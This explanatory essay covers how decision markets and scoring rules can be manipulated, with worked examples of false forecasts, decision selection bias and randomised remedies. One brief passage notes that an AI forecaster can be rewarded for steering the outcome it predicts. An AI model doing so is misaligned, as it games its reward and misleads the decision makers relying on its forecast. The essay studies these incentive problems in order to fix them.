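# How forecasts that trigger decisions can be gamed

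## What it means for a forecast to trigger a decision

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Public platforms such as Kalshi and Polymarket now handle billions of dollars of these bets a month, and most of the prices only inform or entertain people. A decision market is a set of prediction markets, one for each possible action, whose prices determine or guide the choice. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, first posted the idea in April 1996, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026). Organisations have begun to try it only in the last few years. People have more reason to distort a price if it settles whether a bank gets a rescue or a chief executive keeps a job than they usually do if it only appears in a newspaper.

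### How bets and scores produce a probability

Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, explains the basic contract through a bank that issues claims in pairs. For $1 a customer receives one contract that pays $1 if the Democrats win the 2008 presidential election and another that pays $1 if they do not. Exactly one of the two will pay, so the bank takes no risk, and the customer can sell either one. Somebody who gives $0.70 for the first contract is in effect putting the chance of a Democratic win at 70% or more. If the price settles at $0.70, it stands for a rough consensus of 70%. (Only rough, because a dollar may be worth more to a trader in one outcome than in the other.)

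Paying a single forecaster takes a formula instead of a market. The formula, called a scoring rule, sets the payment based on the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a company uses the quadratic, or Brier, rule, which pays $100 minus $100 times the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster believes the chance is 70%. Reporting 70% brings $91 if the event happens and $51 if it does not, or $79 on average. Reporting 90% brings $99 or $19, which averages $75. Reporting 50% brings $75 either way. Any departure from the true belief lowers the average payment by $100 times the square of the departure. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome earns more on average by reporting their true belief than by making any other report.

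The two methods can be combined. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a market scoring rule in which each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one and gains or loses the difference between the two forecasts' scores. Moving the forecast from 50% to 70% earns $16 if the event happens and loses $24 if it does not, so a trader who believes in 70% expects to gain $4. The incentive to be honest is already imperfect, because someone who can trade twice may earn more by misleading the other traders first and correcting them afterwards.

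### From reporting to acting

All this rests on an assumption that John McCarthy stated in an early paper on scoring rules (1956): neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this assumption and then drops it. The assumption holds for bets on rain, which don't affect the weather. But a decision, as Chen and colleagues put it, "changes the observed future": if a board replaces its chief executive, nobody will see what the company would have earned under the old one. A market used to make a decision therefore has to price the outcome of each option, even though only the chosen option's outcome will be observed.

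Published odds can influence what people do even when no rule requires them to act. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) distinguishes systems in which the outcome does not depend on the price from reflexive ones, in which people change their behaviour in response to the price. After a high US inflation figure in April 2024, the market-implied chance of a Federal Reserve rate cut that June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day, and the new probability became a reference point for commentary and trading. Nechepurenko does not claim that every such number changes events. The effect should be strongest when a price move lasts and the public trusts its source, and weak when the price soon reverses.

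Officials may also use market odds as advice. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a Federal Reserve staff paper that does not represent the Board's views, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compare Kalshi's prices with surveys and other market forecasts, and judge the prices valuable to policymakers. There is little evidence, however, that policymakers rely on them. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) puts about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume in sports, and finds accurate markets on economic news and policy but little sign that anyone uses them to make decisions.

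Hanson's plan for chief executives began as advice of this kind. In *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down*, he proposed a second market in each company's stock, where all trades would be cancelled and refunded unless the chief executive left within a year. Traders in a conditional market like this need only consider the scenarios in which the condition is met, because they get their money back otherwise. The price would therefore estimate what the company is worth under a different chief executive. If it stayed well above the ordinary share price, informed traders would in effect be advising the chief executive to leave. The directors could ignore this advice, though perhaps at some risk of a lawsuit.

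By 2000 the forecasts had become binding instead of advisory. Hanson imagines a company, OldTek, that writes two conditional markets into its charter, one for keeping the chief executive and one for dismissal. If the dismissal price is clearly higher, the board must dismiss the chief executive within the next quarter. "Clearly higher" might mean that the best offer to buy in the dismissal market exceeds the best offer to sell in the other for 90% of the quarter's last week. A rule like this, which turns forecasts into an action, is called a decision rule. Under it, a manipulator no longer has to convince the directors with a false price, and only has to sustain that price for most of a known week.

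When a market only advises directors, they may act on facts that traders lack. The conditional prices then partly reflect traders' guesses about those facts, a distortion known as decision selection bias. The blog post *Advisory Futarchy* treats this as the main difficulty with advisory markets and proposes reducing it by announcing the time of the decision and encouraging insiders to trade.

Futarchy is Hanson's extension of the charter rule to government. Citizens vote on goals, their representatives define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise that measure. *An Introduction to Futarchy* (Buterin, 2014) gives the example of a bank bailout. One token pays $1 per trillion dollars of GDP in ten years' time if the bailout goes ahead, and another pays the same if it does not. Over two weeks, the bailout token averages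 $24.94 and the other averages $26.20, so the government rejects the bailout and the trades in the bailout token are reversed. The rule uses a time-weighted average price so that a brief spike cannot decide the outcome.

Nobody has built the chief executive market. FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* instead asked an AI forecaster about eight large companies. (FutureSearch sells such forecasts.) At all eight, the median forecast of earnings three years out was lower if the chief executive was replaced, but the difference was small compared with the uncertainty. For Tesla, the median was $2.33 a share if Elon Musk was replaced and $2.35 if he stayed. The median forecast of Tesla's share price was $320 if he was replaced and $430 if he stayed. A charter tied to earnings would therefore give almost no reason to prefer either option, while one tied to the share price would keep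 him, so whoever picks the measure has a lot of influence over the decision.

### Prices, events and rulings

OldTek's scheme can be gamed in three ways. A trader can push the price. Someone can tamper with the event, as when an executive delays bad news until the shares have paid out. Someone can also influence the resolution, which is the ruling on what happened. For example, if a chief executive gives up the title but stays on as chairman, it is open to dispute whether they have "left". The data feed, person or voting procedure that supplies the resolution is called an oracle.

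Traders are the most obvious group that might game such a forecast, but operators and the forecasting system might too. Operators write the contract, choose the averaging period and appoint the oracle, and they may favour one result. When a single AI model supplies the number, its output directly affects the decision. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward a forecaster for influencing the outcome it predicts.

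Many real cases of tampering come from betting markets that trigger no policy. They are still informative, because moving a settlement price or pressuring an oracle works the same way whether or not the result triggers a policy. However, these cases lack an outside stake, which is whatever a trader gains or loses from the decision itself, apart from winnings in the market.

Suppose OldTek is worth $50 a share with its chief executive and $52 without, and traders know it. The chief executive buys 200,000 shares in the "keep" market at an average of $51.50, which lifts the price above the dismissal price, and stays in the job. The shares are worth $50, so the chief executive loses $300,000. That trade would be a mistake for someone with no other interest, but the loss is small for a chief executive whose job is worth $3 million. If the attempt fails and the board dismisses the chief executive,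 the market refunds the purchase. In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson lists this problem among the objections to the idea, since gains from the decision might outweigh losses on the trade.

Hanson argues that other traders will profit by selling the overpriced shares, which forces the manipulator to keep buying. In his model, a manipulator's wish to bias the price has no effect if other traders know how strong it is. It does harm when they have to guess its strength and the manipulator also has real information. This is why OldTek's charter would require the chief executive to trade under their own name.

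The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because correcting a price can be risky. Buterin imagines an analyst who thinks a chief executive adds 8 cents to a share worth about $7.20, while prices in the two markets differ by 30 cents. The analyst could sell in the "keep" market and buy in the other. But the chief executive will probably stay, so the purchases will probably be refunded, leaving the analyst with only a bet against the company. The share price could easily end up $2.50 higher or lower for unrelated reasons, which is a lot of risk to take over a 22-cent disagreement. Buterin concludes that futarchy suits large decisions better than small ones.

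### Forecasts that alter their own accuracy

A forecast that triggers a decision can go wrong even when nobody is trying to cheat. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) describes the difficulty using a response function, f(p), which gives the true probability of an event once the forecast p has been published and acted on. For rain, f is constant, because the chance of rain is the same whatever the forecaster announces.

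Suppose a charity appeal attracts more donors when people expect it to succeed, so that publishing a forecast p makes the true chance of success f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. A published forecast of 80% makes the true chance 52%. Publishing 52% instead makes it 40.8%, so that forecast is wrong too. A self-consistent forecast is one that is still correct after people have reacted to it, which means p = f(p). Solving p = 0.2 + 0.4p gives p = 1/3. No other forecast is self-consistent, because the line's slope is 0.4 and each correction therefore shrinks the distance from 1/3 to two fifths of its previous size.

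A forecast is self-fulfilling if it causes itself to be correct, and self-defeating if it causes itself to be incorrect. In everyday speech, many people would call the 80% forecast self-fulfilling because it helps the appeal, but it doesn't meet the strict definition, since the chance only reaches 52%.

Some response functions allow several self-consistent forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response function they choose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once published. The 60% forecast is a tipping point. If the newspaper publishes 70%, the true chance becomes 71.8%, and if it publishes 50%, the true chance becomes 47.6%. Accuracy alone gives the newspaper no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, although the difference matters to depositors.

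There may also be no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised Covid case in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half. Distancing always works, and without it infections always spread, so a forecast above one half leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many. The cause is the jump in the response function f at one half, since a continuous response function always has at least one self-consistent forecast. Any rule that triggers action when a probability crosses a threshold can create such a jump.

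Boeken and colleagues propose solving this by forecasting the outcome of each option separately, for example many infections without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts stay true whatever the officials do, provided that forecasting affects infections only through their choice. Traders in conditional markets make forecasts of this form. Paying them for these forecasts is difficult, because only the forecasts for the chosen option can be scored. Chen and colleagues prove that a trader can then profit by lying, even with no stake outside the market.

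## How a false forecast pays in a solar-or-wind market

Chen and colleagues give an example in which an expert with no stake in the decision outside the market can still expect to earn more by lying. A company wants to invest in either solar or wind energy, and runs a conditional market on each to forecast its chance of making a profit. When trading closes, the company will choose the option with the higher forecast. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. One expert, who has yet to trade, agrees with the wind forecast but has bad news about solar and puts its chance of a profit at only 1/3.

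### Calling wind hopeless

As in other markets of this kind, a trader who changes a forecast earns the new forecast's score minus the old one's, and bets on the rejected option are void. Here a forecast's score is 1 minus twice the squared difference between the forecast and the result.

Suppose the expert honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3. Wind now has the higher forecast, so the company invests in wind and the solar bets are void. The expert did not change the wind forecast and so earns nothing, despite steering the company away from the worse investment.

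Suppose the expert lowers solar to 1/3 and also claims that wind has no chance of a profit. The company invests in solar. If solar makes a loss, the new forecast scores 7/9 and the old one 1/9, so the expert gains 2/3. If solar makes a profit, the scores are reversed and the expert loses 2/3. The expert thinks a loss is twice as likely as a profit, so the expected gain is 2/3 × 2/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The false forecast for wind does not reduce this gain, because it is void. The company has a 1/3 chance of a profit when it could have had 2/5.

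The expert's bad news about solar pays only if the company goes ahead with solar. Good news can also tempt an expert to give a false forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%, while an expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. An honest expert earns nothing, because the manager hires B, whose forecast the expert had no reason to change. By pretending that B is incompetent, the expert gets A hired and collects the reward for raising A's forecast by ten points.

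Under the quadratic rule, a trader who corrects the forecast for an option expects to earn twice the square of the correction if the company chooses that option. The trader therefore wants the company to choose whichever option the market was most wrong about, which may not be the best one.

The example assumes that nobody trades after the expert. A later trader with the same beliefs could move wind back to 2/5 and expect to earn 0.32 at the expert's expense. But the expert could tell a smaller lie by cutting wind only to 33%, which still puts solar narrowly ahead. If another trader corrects this lie, the expert expects to lose only about 0.01. Since the possible gain is 0.22, the lie is worthwhile if the chance that nobody corrects it is more than about 4%. A rule like OldTek's, which requires the price gap to last for most of a week, at least gives other traders time to respond.

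### Why changing the payment is not enough

An expert can also score higher by lying when the company consults only that expert, without a market. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), the first formal analysis of this problem. Option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has 25%. Suppose the expert's score is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. An honest expert gets A chosen and scores about 0.70 whether A succeeds or fails. An expert who claims that A has only a 20% chance gets B chosen instead, and averages about 0.756 by forecasting B honestly.

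B pays better because it will probably fail, which makes its outcome easier to predict. Scoring rules that treat success and failure alike give higher average scores when the outcome is more certain, so an expert would score highest if the company chose something sure to fail.

Othman and Sandholm's solution for a single expert is an asymmetric rule, which rewards success more than failure. One such rule pays $100 × (2p − p²) if the chosen option succeeds and charges $100 × p² if it fails, where p is the forecast for that option. An honest expert expects to earn $100 × p², which is $25 for A and $6.25 for B. The expert now wants the company to choose the option most likely to succeed, and does best by reporting that option's chance of success truthfully. The rule still doesn't reward honesty about the rejected option. Boeken and colleagues find the same limit in their more general setting.

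The asymmetric rule doesn't remove the incentive to lie in the solar-or-wind market. A trader who reports honestly still earns nothing, while one who claims that wind has no chance of success earns an expected $11.11. This is because the market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast, and only the solar forecast still needs improving.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make every trader's honest forecast their most profitable one in a market that always takes the top-rated option. Chen and colleagues extended the proof to any decision rule that sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen. To see why, suppose wind will finish ahead whatever two experts report. They agree about wind, but one gives solar a 10% chance of a profit and the other gives it 30%. The company will never learn how solar would have done, so it can pay them only according to how wind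 turns out. Both experts therefore expect the same payment for the same report. If a report is the most profitable one for the first expert, it is also the most profitable for the second, and it can't be honest for both. Under a flat fee, they would gain nothing by lying, but they would also have no reason to be accurate.

People who design such markets still worry about this result. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), a report on a planned system for group reasoning and decisions, cites it as evidence that using markets to make real decisions is hard.

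### Giving every option a chance

The decision maker can fix this by choosing at random, giving every option some chance, and dividing each score by the probability of the option chosen. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who only has time to mark one question on each exam. Students will neglect a question they know the assistant will probably skip. If every question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for proportionately more when they are, students have reason to work on all of them.

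Suppose the company takes the leading option with 99% probability and the other with 1%. An honest expert puts wind in the lead, so the company has a 1% chance of picking solar. If it does, the score for the solar correction is multiplied by 100, which makes the expected payment 0.01 × 100 × 2/9, or 2/9 again. An expert who calls wind hopeless gets solar chosen 99% of the time and also expects 2/9 from the solar correction. But the company still has a 1% chance of picking wind, in which case the score for the false wind forecast is multiplied by 100. This reduces the liar's expected payment by 0.32, so the liar loses about 0.10 on average, while the honest expert gains 0.22.

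The experts don't need to know the probabilities in advance, as long as they trust the company to give every option some chance and to adjust the scores correctly.

In this example, choosing at random lowers the company's chance of making a profit by less than 0.07 percentage points, because there is only a 1% chance that it takes the worse investment, which is 6.7 points less likely to make a profit. The lie would have lowered its chance by the full 6.7 points. But the same 1% would be hard to accept if the worse option were a disaster. Hudson doubts that people can commit to choosing sufficiently bad options at random, or that they know the exact probabilities with which they will act.

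The payments also become extreme. If each point of score is worth $1,000, the honest expert expects $222 on average, but gets nothing 99% of the time and otherwise wins or loses $66,667. The calculation assumes that experts care only about the average, and few people would accept those terms. Cutting the chance of solar to 0.1% would leave the average unchanged but make the largest gains and losses ten times bigger. Chen and colleagues point out that because the payments vary inversely with an option's probability, the organiser's worst-case loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The organiser's budget therefore limits how small the probability can be.

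Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show how to run the repaired market with ordinary contracts. A contract on solar making a profit might cost 33 cents. It pays $100 if the company picks solar, which has a 1% chance, and then makes a profit. Otherwise it pays nothing, and unlike in Hanson's conditional markets, traders get no refund if the company picks wind. A trader can never lose more than the purchase price, so the organiser doesn't have to collect $66,667 from an unlucky expert, though it must still be able to pay the winners.

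### Ways to keep taking the best option

A simpler approach is to ask one expert for a recommendation and pay them a share of the profit. If a profitable project would earn $10 million and an unprofitable one nothing, an expert with a 1% share expects $40,000 from wind and about $33,300 from solar, so they recommend wind. The company can always follow the advice. Chen and colleagues prove that such payments can work for any decision maker who maximises expected value. The payments fail for someone who would rather draw lots between two options than take either one, for example because a lottery seems fairer.

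The company gives up a lot of information in return. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that when the expert's report drives the decision, the expected value of the recommended option is the only thing the decision maker can get the expert to report truthfully. Nobody has settled how to reward several advisers who disagree. The company must also be able to measure what it wants, which is easy with profit but, as Hudson points out, often difficult elsewhere.

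Hudson's alternative is to ask two or more forecasters and pay each one their own score minus the average score of the others. If one forecaster steers the company towards a more predictable option, everyone's score rises and the gain cancels out. The company believes the more favourable forecast for each option. In the solar-or-wind case, a forecaster who called wind hopeless would achieve nothing, because the company would use the other forecaster's estimate of 2/5. Hudson proves that the company then always picks the best option, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this.

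The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same things, which is a serious limitation. Suppose one still believes that solar has a 2/3 chance, while the other knows that it is 1/3. The company would believe the higher figure and choose solar, then pay the better-informed forecaster 2/9 for having been right. Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial problem with eight options and eight outcomes. The method prevented the networks from steering the decision towards predictable options, even when random changes to the network made the paired forecasts differ. The result is encouraging, but the test was very different from a market in which people hold different private information. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) extends joint scoring to the separate problem of getting forecasters to report only what matters for the choice.

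The company could also score the experts on something it will learn whatever it decides. In Wang and Pfeiffer's *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), the company has its own imperfect evidence about one of the options, such as a private test result. The experts forecast that result, and the company pays them as soon as the forecasting ends. Their pay no longer depends on the decision, so the company can take the best option every time.

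The test has to be informative, though. Suppose it comes back positive for two thirds of profitable projects and one third of unprofitable ones. An expert who gives wind a 2/5 chance of a profit should forecast a positive wind test with probability 7/15, and one who gives solar a 1/3 chance should forecast 4/9. The gap between wind and solar shrinks from 6.7 percentage points in the chance of a profit to 2.2 in the chance of a positive test. Under the quadratic rule, the reward for correcting a forecast falls to a ninth of what it was, so an outside stake could outweigh it more easily.

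The experts must not find out the result early, and the company has to report it honestly. A company without evidence of its own could get some from an adviser who receives a share of the profits, or from two experts whose reports it checks against each other, as long as the adviser or the two experts don't collude with the forecasters. Wang and Pfeiffer tested only the basic version, in a computer simulation with three learning agents. After about five million rounds, the decisions were as good as those of a statistical model that could see all the evidence. No one knows whether people would learn to behave this way.

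### Experts who care about the decision

None of these schemes is designed for an expert with an outside stake. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), Boutilier considers a division head who forecasts demand for a new product and would gain influence if the company developed it. He proposes paying for accuracy as usual but deducting whatever the expert gains from the decision. If approval is worth $50,000 to the division head, the company deducts $50,000 when it approves the product, so the division head has no reason to exaggerate demand.

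The expert may also have no reason to take part, since they might do better by staying silent and hoping for approval. To prevent this, the company has to make cooperation worth at least $50,000 in total to the expert, even when it rejects the product. The company can afford this if the expert's stake is small compared with its own, or if the two usually want the same thing.

The company also needs to know the size of the expert's stake. If it knows each of the expert's possible gains to within $10,000, and always uses the same point in the range, such as the midpoint, the expert can gain at most $10,000 by lying. The harm to the company is also limited, because a small misreport changes the decision only when the forecast is close to the threshold, where the company is nearly indifferent between the options.

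The problem is much harder if the firm doesn't know the manager's stake. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, studies a manager who may overstate demand to win approval for an expansion. Suppose the manager could have either of two stakes, whatever their forecast. Cowgill proves that if a scheme asks only for the forecast and makes honesty optimal for every such manager, the decision cannot depend on the forecast. A deduction that exactly offsets a $50,000 stake is too small for a manager with a $60,000 stake, and the firm cannot tell the two apart.

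It can also help to ask managers for their stake, meaning how much the expansion is worth to them. In Cowgill's example, the firm gains 1 unit from expanding if demand is high and loses 1 if it is low. It expands if the manager's stake and forecast add up to at least 1, and the manager pays 1 unit if demand then turns out to be low. A manager who gives high demand a 70% chance expects to pay 0.3, so they want the expansion only if their stake is at least 0.3. The firm's rule approves the expansion in exactly those cases, so the manager gains nothing by lying. But the firm turns down a manager with the same forecast and a stake of 0.2, although expanding would have earned it 0.4 on average.

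Boutilier and Cowgill both assume the company will observe demand whether or not it goes ahead. Their schemes therefore do not solve the solar-or-wind problem, where the company learns only how the chosen investment performs. Boutilier also sketches a market version, in which the organiser deducts each trader's stake from their pay. That might work among a few colleagues, but the organiser of an anonymous market would not know what to deduct.

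## A market asked to choose between two coins

The expert in the solar-or-wind market had to lie to mislead the company. But even when every trader is honest and well informed, a conditional market can put the higher price on the worse option because of decision selection bias. If a choice depends on information that has yet to arrive, the choice will reveal something about that information, and traders account for this when they bid.

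Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* used this problem in 2015 to argue that a society run by futarchy could make the wrong decision. Ten years later the blogger Dynomight reduced it to a thought experiment with two coins, and Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, turned the thought experiment into a real market.

### Why traders paid 90 cents for the worse coin

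Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has its own market, where traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. A day before the markets close, the organiser reveals whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. At the close, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds everyone who traded in the other market.

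Until the reveal, A was the slightly better choice, and all the traders knew it. They still bid B up to about 90%, according to Manifold's newsletter, *Experiments with Futarchy*. Suppose a trader buys B at 90 cents. If B turns out to be the always-heads coin, its price jumps to nearly $1, the organiser flips it, and the trader gains 10 cents. If B always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and the trader gets the 90 cents back. Since the trader can't lose money, B is worth buying at any price below $1.

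B may have stopped short of $1 because traders weren't sure the market would react properly to the reveal. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson allows for this by giving the market some chance of picking the wrong coin anyway. If that chance is about 14%, B is worth 90 cents. If it is 50%, meaning the choice doesn't depend on what kind of coin B is, B is worth only 59 cents.

The 90% price was therefore a reasonable estimate of how often B would land heads in the cases where the organiser flipped it. But someone who has to choose a coin before the reveal needs the chance of heads if they flip B now, which is 59%.

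By the close the price was right, because everyone then knew what B was. The rule even works well: it takes B if B always lands heads and A otherwise, which gives heads 83.6% of the time. The early price does harm only if it affects the decision. It could do so through a time-weighted average, which is meant to protect against manipulation. Thirteen days at 90 cents followed by one day at zero average 84 cents, so a rule based on a two-week average would pick a coin that everyone knew would land tails. (Traders who foresaw this would bid less for B from the start.)

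Another user created derivative markets on the two coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained. The newsletter accepts the result but questions how much it matters, arguing that traders rarely know exact odds, that news rarely arrives on a schedule just before a decision, and that an organisation could consult several markets instead of letting one market settle itself. The first point is weak because the bias doesn't depend on exact odds. The second is also doubtful, since companies often expect trial results or quarterly accounts shortly before a decision.

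Manifold's users later tried futarchy at rock paper scissors, in a best-of-seven match against a user called Tumbles. Tumbles locked in a move before each round. Traders then bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors, and the option with the highest price at a fixed time became Manifold's move. Tumbles could also bet, except in the last 12 hours of a round, and so could try to mislead the others. Manifold won 4–3, but random play would win half of such matches, and the newsletter doesn't treat the result as a meaningful test.

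### When the decision can come first

In Dynomight's second version, the bias lasts until the decision. Every day the organiser draws a whole number from 1 to 30. If it is a 1, the organiser immediately settles the markets and flips the coin with the higher price. If it is a 2, the organiser reveals what kind of coin B is. Nothing happens on any other number. Settlement and the reveal are equally likely to come first.

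Let U be the price of B before either happens, and suppose it is above A's 60 cents. If settlement comes first, the organiser flips B and a buyer gains 0.59 − U on average. If the reveal comes first, there is a 59% chance that B always lands heads, which earns the buyer 1 − U, and a 41% chance of a refund. With no other noise, traders stop bidding B up when a buyer expects to gain nothing:

(0.59 − U) + 0.59(1 − U) = 0

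This gives U = 1.18/1.59, or about 0.74. B costs more than A, so the market picks the worse coin whenever settlement comes first.

The mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the reduction could be much larger. If the chance that B always lands heads is q instead of 59%, the same calculation gives a price of 2q/(1 + q), which is above 60 cents when q is more than about 43%. Traders could therefore price a coin with a 44% chance of heads above one with a 60% chance.

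This also lets people game the decision without trading. Someone who wants a weak project adopted could announce that a conclusive test result may arrive before the decision. Traders know they will probably get their money back if the test goes badly, so they pay more for the project, and the project may win if the decision comes before the result.

### Changing the order of events

Hanson agrees that both coin prices are badly biased and that nobody should base a decision on them. He blames the bias on the order of events, in which traders set a price, then information arrives, and then someone decides. He thinks organisers can usually avoid this order.

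One way is to announce the time of the decision just beforehand and decide as soon as the prices have formed. Traders then have no reveal to wait for, so B is worth 59 cents and A wins. If insiders, such as a company's directors, have the missing information, they can trade on it before the decision, although insider trading has its own dangers.

Neither remedy works if nobody knows when the decision will come. For that case, Hanson would hold a market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option. A bet on B then counts only if the organiser flips B immediately, so B's price falls back to 59 cents. If waiting does no harm and the reveal is sure to come, waiting leads to heads 83.6% of the time, so traders should favour it. This method suits a board that controls its own timetable, but is less useful to a government facing a bank run. It also needs enough traders in each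 market.

Hanson also argues that the problem is rare. His post *Decision Selection Bias* describes a board that knows exactly what the company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. He constructs a case in which the traders' best estimate favours dismissal but the conditional prices favour keeping the chief executive. He calls this a worst case, and supports his argument by showing many other relationships between the two values. His argument offers some reassurance about ordinary decisions, but less about proposals written by people who want to exploit the bias.

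In *Mantic Monday* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests another fix, in which traders predict today what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. In his example, the economy grows 3 percentage points more under the Democrats than under the Republicans, whether or not somebody strikes oil. An oil strike would help the economy and also make a Republican victory more likely, so ordinary conditional prices show a Democratic advantage of only 1.4 points. Predictions of the election-eve prices show the full 3 points, because by then everyone will know whether somebody has struck oil.

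The repair works in Bailey's market. B's price on the last day will be about $1 or about nothing, and today's average prediction of that price is 59 cents. The repair fails in Dynomight's second version, where half the time the final price will be the biased 74 cents. The average prediction is then about 67 cents, which still puts B ahead of A. Alexander acknowledges that his method can't correct for information that remains hidden until the decision. The method also creates a new target for manipulation, because the secondary bets pay out according to a price. Pushing up the price of an option that is going to lose costs little when the market refunds the trades.

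### Traders' beliefs and the Bronze Bull

Hanson's remedies deal with information that comes from outside the market. The 2026 essay *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders can create the bias by themselves. Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. Building it would slightly reduce national welfare. But traders believe the market would approve such a luxury only if the economy were strong, so they pay more for contracts conditional on approval, and the bull gets built.

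Suppose a strong economy adds 100 points to welfare, the bull subtracts 1 point, and strong and weak economies are equally likely. Suppose the market would approve the bull in 60% of strong economies and 40% of weak ones. Approval then implies a 60% chance of a strong economy, and rejection implies a 40% chance, so the contract conditional on approval is worth 59 points and the one conditional on rejection is worth 40. A useful bailout could fail for the opposite reason, if traders took its approval as a sign that a crisis was coming.

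The essay's mathematical model assumes this link between approval and the economy, and the essay explains only in words where the link comes from. A trader who has good news about the economy and expects good times to bring approval puts all their money into the approval contracts instead of splitting it between the two markets. Their buying makes approval more likely, which confirms the belief. Economists call this a sunspot equilibrium, in which an arbitrary belief persists because people act on it.

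Whether the belief can survive depends on how much the traders have already learned from each other. Suppose prices already reflect everything the traders know when the market is about to decide. Approval then reveals nothing new, and the approval contracts are worth 49 points, the average of 50 minus the cost of the bull. Anyone can profit by selling them at 59. A trader can also buy the rejection contracts, which start at 40, until their price passes 49. The market then rejects the bull, and the trader's contracts are worth 50 points, because a rejection the trader caused is no sign of a weak economy.

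That trader needs enough money to move the price, and must be confident that the others are following a superstition and don't have bad news of their own. If information is still scattered among the traders, it may be impossible to know which is true. The essay is right that the bias should be worst in this situation, which is also when people most want a market to pool what they know. But it doesn't show that trading would normally produce the bias.

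The essay's evidence from practice is thin. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features, conditional on the company testing them. A study by Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found "a very large optimism bias" in the features with low and intermediate prices. The essay suggests that traders took a decision to test a feature as evidence that it was good. But Ford later said that the markets included features it never showed to customers, and that it may have refunded some bets recorded as losses in the data. Managers also chose what to test, so even if the essay is right about Ford, the case shows the bias that Hanson already accepts in advisory markets.

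### Settling one market in a hundred

Making some decisions at random weakens the link between the choice and hidden information. Since adopting bad policies at random could be expensive, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise accept. If the bets settle as usual, this changes the prices very little, because fewer than one rejection in 20 would be random if the market would accept half of all proposals. A reader commenting on Hanson's post asks whether the bets would have to be conditional on the decision being random. Based on this arithmetic, they probably would, unless the payments also changed.

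In the bull example, deciding 5% of cases by coin toss only narrows the gap between the two prices from 19 points to 18. In Bailey's market, a 1% chance of flipping the lower-priced coin would leave B worth 99 cents. Dividing each payment by the probability of the choice, as Chen and colleagues propose, would lower B's value to exactly 59 cents, because the rare cases in which the organiser flips a coin that always lands tails would count 100 times as much.

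The alternative is to settle only the bets on random decisions and refund all the others. In a 2006 article, Hanson described rolling two dice and, if both came up one, tossing a coin to decide the policy. The prices conditional on that roll would show the policy's effect, because the result of a coin toss gives no information about anything else. Officials could use these prices to guide their other decisions.

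The Bronze Bull essay objects that this would let rich companies buy decisions. Suppose the government settles 1% of its markets, each after a coin toss between two contractors. In the other 99%, officials give the job to the contractor with the higher market price 80% of the time. Pork, Inc. is the worse contractor but has more money. If it keeps its market price higher than its rival's, officials give it the job in 79.2% of all cases, while its bets settle only in the 0.5% of cases where it wins a coin toss.

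If the job is worth $1 million to Pork, the manipulation brings in $792,000 on average. Pork could therefore risk up to $158 million before its expected losses outweighed the gain.

The arithmetic is correct, but the limit is 158 times Pork's profit from the job, which is about 16 times the contract's price if the profit margin is 10%. The essay also counts the cost of tying up money for honest traders but leaves it out for Pork. If the market lasts three months and Pork could earn 4% a year elsewhere, tying up its money costs 1%, on top of the 0.5% it expects to lose on the bets. That total of 1.5% lowers the limit to about 53 times Pork's profit.

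Even so, honest traders have little reason to oppose Pork. Suppose its contracts trade at 60 cents and are worth 50. Betting against them costs 40 cents and gains 10 on average if the bet settles, a return of 25%. But the bet has only a 0.5% chance of settling, so the expected return is 0.125%, well below the 1% the trader could earn elsewhere.

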